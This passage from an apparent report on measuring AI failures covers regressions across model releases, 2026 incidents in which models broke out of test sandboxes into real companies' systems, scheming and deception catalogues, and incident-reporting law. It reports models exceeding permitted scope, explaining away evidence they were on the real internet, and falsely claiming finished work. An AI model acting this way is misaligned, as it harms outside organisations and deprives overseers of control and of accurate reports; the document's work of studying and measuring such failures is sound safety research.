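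A developer can replace a bad grader and still compare the old and new models if it has stored the old model's answers and runs the new grader on both models' answers.

The developer also needs a comparison group. It can finish training two copies of a partly trained model, one with the fix and one without, and randomly assign users to them. This costs much less than training two models from scratch, but it cannot test a change to the earliest stages of training. For a fault that could seriously hurt people, the developer can replay past conversations through both copies instead of giving users the unfixed one.

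A fix can also cause new faults, or *displaced failures*. Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more against users. When Anthropic had it continue older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, it corrected course 37% of the time, but its pushback could feel excessive. Anthropic reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which corrected course only 10% of the time. Haiku would look better than Opus if only flattery were counted, but worse if only complaints about argumentative answers were counted.

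Fixing one failure in GPT-5.4 may also have led to another. The model asked for far fewer needless confirmations than GPT-5.2, but OpenAI also found that it sought much less context in health conversations and that it was worse at asking for information that might be missing. No one has shown that the two changes have the same cause. A developer who trains a model to ask fewer questions should still measure how often it fails to ask a necessary one.

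OpenAI made a broader check in May 2026, when it introduced "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. It compared everyday chats with and without the summaries and found that the responses were roughly comparable and users had no meaningful preference. This suggests that the summaries did not make everyday chats less useful, but the comparison could miss faults that users like.

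Some test cases should also come from a source the developer did not use in training. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that had produced none of the training examples. A developer could similarly train against a failure pattern using examples from some subjects and test the fix on others.

Finally, the developer has to measure again after later releases. OpenAI's simulated conversations show why. These are the shares of unacceptable answers, all from one set of results published in July 2026:

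| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 24.7% | 14.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.0% | 8.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 4.7% | 14.4% |

By GPT-5.4, results on all three subjects had improved twice in a row. All three then got much worse with GPT-5.5, and the self-harm results had not recovered by GPT-5.6 Sol. These faults occur more often in the test than in ordinary use, but the test is the same for every model.

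A few clean releases are therefore weak evidence that a fault is permanently fixed. If each new model had a one-in-five chance of bringing the fault back, three clean releases in a row would still happen about half the time. The chance of an unbroken clean run would fall below 5% only after 14 releases, which would take more than two years at the pace of the GPT-5 series. It makes more sense to keep measuring the fault in every new model, even after it seems to have disappeared.

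## Finding patterns across several developers

A developer can measure every new model carefully and still miss a pattern because it sees too few of the cases. Suppose a fault in a testing service affects one simulation in 10,000, and four developers each run 5,000 simulations there. Each developer has a 39% chance of seeing the fault and a 9% chance of seeing it more than once. If they pooled their records, those chances would rise to 86% and 59%.

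Pooling also helps developers find the cause. A developer whose model misbehaves in the testing service will naturally look for the fault in the model. If three other companies' models had misbehaved there too, the service would be the first thing to check.

### The test-environment incidents of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, two days later, the company began to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the following day it had found three incidents in which Claude had entered the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed.

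All three incidents came from tests built by Irregular, a company that checks AI models for security risks. In these tests, a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a made-up company's computers. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet connected.

Anthropic told Irregular on July 27. On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that its models had also reached the internet and entered a real website, according to OpenAI (2026). The other companies' cases came out over the next seven weeks:

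| Company | How it learned of its cases | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Searched its own test records | July 30, and a fourth case in September |
| OpenAI | Irregular told it on July 29 | August 4 |
| Meta | Irregular told it in late July | Early August |
| Google | Irregular told it in late July | Mid-September |

The Information first reported Meta's case, which Meta then confirmed (Fortune, 2026). Google confirmed its cases after a report in the Wall Street Journal. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. A Google vice president said the company had not disclosed this because "the model acted appropriately". Gemini reportedly took no information, apparently because it recognized that it was in the wrong place.

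That is a reasonable view of Google's own cases, but other developers could have learned from them. A case where a model stopped is useful evidence when other companies' models kept going in much the same situation.

In August, while collecting records for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently, Anthropic found an incident from January that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is only a modest test of the search, because one that recognised half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

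### What the cases had in common

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the other companies' cases to the issue that Anthropic disclosed first. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real web domain, and a few models mistook the domain for their target. Such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. They were hard to spot in the logs because models in these tests are supposed to behave like attackers.

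Outsiders could connect the cases because the companies had named their tester. By August 5, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) had pointed out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts both named Irregular. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concludes that the apparent series of breakouts was largely one problem at one supplier. A letter to Meta from the Office of US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) instead treats Meta's incident and those of its competitors as evidence of what the models themselves may do when developers reduce their safeguards.

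The supplier's mistake explains how the models could reach real systems, but not why some of them carried on. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had identified two recurring faults in Claude: it tended to explain away evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to do harm to finish its task. Researchers edited the record of the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, to make it clearer that the systems were real, and then reran it. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

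Matching names don't explain every case either. Anthropic's first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and only one involved a matching name. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) notes that OpenAI's models got out in July without any configuration error. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had deliberately left internet access on to make its tests more realistic.

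UK AISI found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope in 10 of its 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) exceeded the scope, compared with 1 of the 35 Sol runs (3%). A gap that large would occur about 2% of the time if the two models were equally prone to this and the runs were independent. The runs probably weren't independent, since UK AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one sustained line of activity by one agent.

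Even so, the four companies' announcements do not allow this kind of comparison, because they describe cases without giving the number of comparable tests each company ran. The institute could also see a connection between two companies' models. According to OpenAI, Sol had used something that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. Neither company could have recognised this from its own records alone.

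Anthropic has since built tests that recreate parts of its own and other companies' incidents. In one test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well these simulations predict real behaviour. It could not have based tests on its competitors' incidents if those companies had kept them secret.

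### Public collections of incidents

Most failures do not pass through a shared supplier that can connect them. People outside the companies have to rely on public collections of cases, which are compiled in different ways.

Editors of the AI Incident Database group published reports under the incident they describe, which removes many duplicates. The database's *OpenAI models*, a list of incidents involving OpenAI's systems, shows six reports for Incident 939, a surveillance campaign, and two for Incident 898, a theft of access to AI services. Incident 939 attracted more coverage, but it was not necessarily three times as harmful. The database can also probably record only a small share of failures. Its incident numbers had reached 939 by February 2025, after several years of work. On a service with a billion turns a day, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns produces 939 cases in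 under two and a half hours.

The OECD's monitor collects news articles automatically, and an AI model summarises and classifies them. The monitor can contain duplicates. On August 6, 2026, it had two entries for Meta's incident. One, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), classes the incident as harm to property. The other, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), states that no damage occurred and gives the type of harm as reputational. The monitor counts both as incidents, although the OECD defines an incident by the harm it causes.

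Counting entries can also understate the number of cases. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is a single entry for a study of nearly 700 cases, so a researcher who counted entries would give Meta's one incident twice the weight of all those cases together.

That study, by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, looked for *scheming*, meaning AI systems acting against their users' intentions or taking covert or deceptive actions. The researchers analysed transcripts that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026, and identified 698 incidents. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* gives the number of transcripts as more than 180,000, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* gives it as over 18,000. Scheming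 would appear in about 0.4% of transcripts by the first count and 3.9% by the second.

Neither figure shows how often AI systems scheme, because both leave out the ordinary conversations that people never post. Publicity can also distort the count. After a post about an agent that deleted someone's files spreads widely, other users are more likely to recognise and report the same failure, and some will repeat the original story. Transcripts can also be incomplete or staged, and outsiders cannot check them without the company's logs.

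The study is more convincing as evidence that these behaviours happen in real use, which a few authentic transcripts are enough to show. Researchers had previously reported some of them only in experiments.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a smaller catalogue of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Twenty-five cases involve both, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence. A developer can use such a catalogue to decide what to test for, but METR adds cases as it finds them, so the total partly reflects how hard it has looked.

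The overlap between two collections can be used to estimate roughly how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one lists 200 incidents, another lists 50, and 10 appear in both. The first collection contains a fifth of the second's incidents. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, there are about 1,000 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. For AI incidents, the estimate will usually be too low because both collections tend to include well-publicised cases and miss obscure ones.

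### Why reports can rise faster than failures

The number of scheming incidents in the Centre's study rose 4.9-fold over the six months. Three things determine how many reports there are:

reports = tasks × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports.

Very different changes in the three can produce the same rise. These combinations are invented:

| Tasks | Failure rate | Share reported | Failures | Reports |
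|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | × 4.9 | No change | × 4.9 | × 4.9 |
| × 2.5 | No change | × 1.96 | × 2.5 | × 4.9 |
| No change | No change | × 4.9 | No change | × 4.9 |
| × 7 | × 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 3.5 | × 4.9 |

In the third row, only people's readiness to report has changed. In the last row, the systems have become twice as reliable, but people experience three and a half times as many failures because they use the systems so much more. A regulator worried about total harm would be right to act on that increase, but it doesn't mean that a developer's latest training made the model worse.

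Reports can lag months behind failures, as the test-environment incidents show. Anthropic's earliest known case dates from January and Google's cases from May, but the announcements came between July and September. A graph of announcements would show a surge in late summer, after Irregular had fixed the problem.

To separate the three causes, researchers need the number of tasks, which only the companies know. Without it, they can partly separate the causes by checking whether reports of scheming have grown faster than all posts about AI agents. If both have grown fivefold, heavier use and greater interest are enough to explain the rise in reports.

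### What the law requires

Two laws already require developers of the most capable models to report some incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act requires this for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets the reporting deadlines. The second law, California's SB 53, took effect in January 2026.

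| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | Those that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| What they report | Serious incidents, as defined above | Deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer by its model |
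| First report due | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Recipient | The European Commission's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |

California would probably not have required a report of the incidents at Irregular, because nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to evade oversight. In the EU they might count as serious cybersecurity breaches, depending on how much harm they did. The public might not have learned anything under either law, because the reports go to officials. Starting in 2027, California's office has to publish an anonymized summary each year, which could reveal patterns across companies, but only among incidents serious enough to report.

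Most patterns of minor failures fall below both thresholds. GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to have completed its work in 259 of every 100,000 turns. At that rate, a service with a billion turns a day would produce about 2.6 million false claims, and the developer would not have to report any of them unless one contributed to serious harm. SB 53 also defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so small losses to millions of people would not count, however large the total.

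The EU's code comes closer, since a developer reporting a serious incident is supposed to include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. But this applies only after a serious incident, and by then the pattern may have been visible for months.

Lowering the thresholds would not help much, since no authority could read 2.6 million reports a day. It would be more useful for companies to report regular figures for common failures, along with the number of turns checked and the grader's error rates. Companies would also have to use the same definitions and similar graders for their figures to be fairly compared.

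Two of the companies whose models misbehaved in Irregular's tests have promised changes. OpenAI said it would develop clearer procedures for reporting incidents in outside tests, and would bring together other AI companies, independent testers and national AI institutes to improve shared practices. Anthropic is setting up a process for regularly publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. OpenAI's promise concerns high-risk tests, so it would not reveal patterns of minor failures in ordinary use, but Anthropic's reports could, depending on the criteria it chooses.

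### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can measure common failures without waiting for companies to share anything. They can replay conversations from WildChat, a public dataset, through a new model in place of the recent private conversations they can't access. To test how well this works, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer for 100,000 random WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in real use.

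Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. For a failure that occurs 10 times in 100,000 turns, a typical WildChat forecast would be about 24 or 4. Outsiders could also use WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, and these predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses.

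*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) shows where the method works by examining its errors across five OpenAI models and 19 categories of failure. GPT-5.1 used its browser as a calculator about as often in the WildChat replay as in real use, although people wrote those conversations more than a year before its release. An old dataset can therefore reveal a new model's habits. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as misreporting what a tool had done, than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

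Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full chain of thought. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found a similarly small rise overall, but the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly detect without seeing the doubts the model hid.

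Sheahan and Carroll tested OpenAI's models together with ChatGPT's safety systems. Outsiders who reach a model through the API may get different safeguards, so the forecasts could be less accurate than these results suggest.

WildChat is useful mainly because anyone can give the same conversations to several companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag apparent misalignment. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs were in the same order.

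GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. The ranking barely changed when OpenAI's older o3 was the judge, but o3 could have the same bias. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring because Petri is a competitor's tool. But the agreement doesn't show that WildChat can measure rare and dangerous behaviour, because Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults such as invented facts.

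A ranking also does not show which faults the companies share, but researchers could look for them by grouping the judge's descriptions of the problems it found in all 15 models. They would need judges from several companies, because a judge is likely to overlook faults it has.

This would work for invented facts or flattery, but not for anything like the incidents at Irregular. Claude had worked alone for 10 to 34 hours in each of those runs, and WildChat contains nothing comparable.
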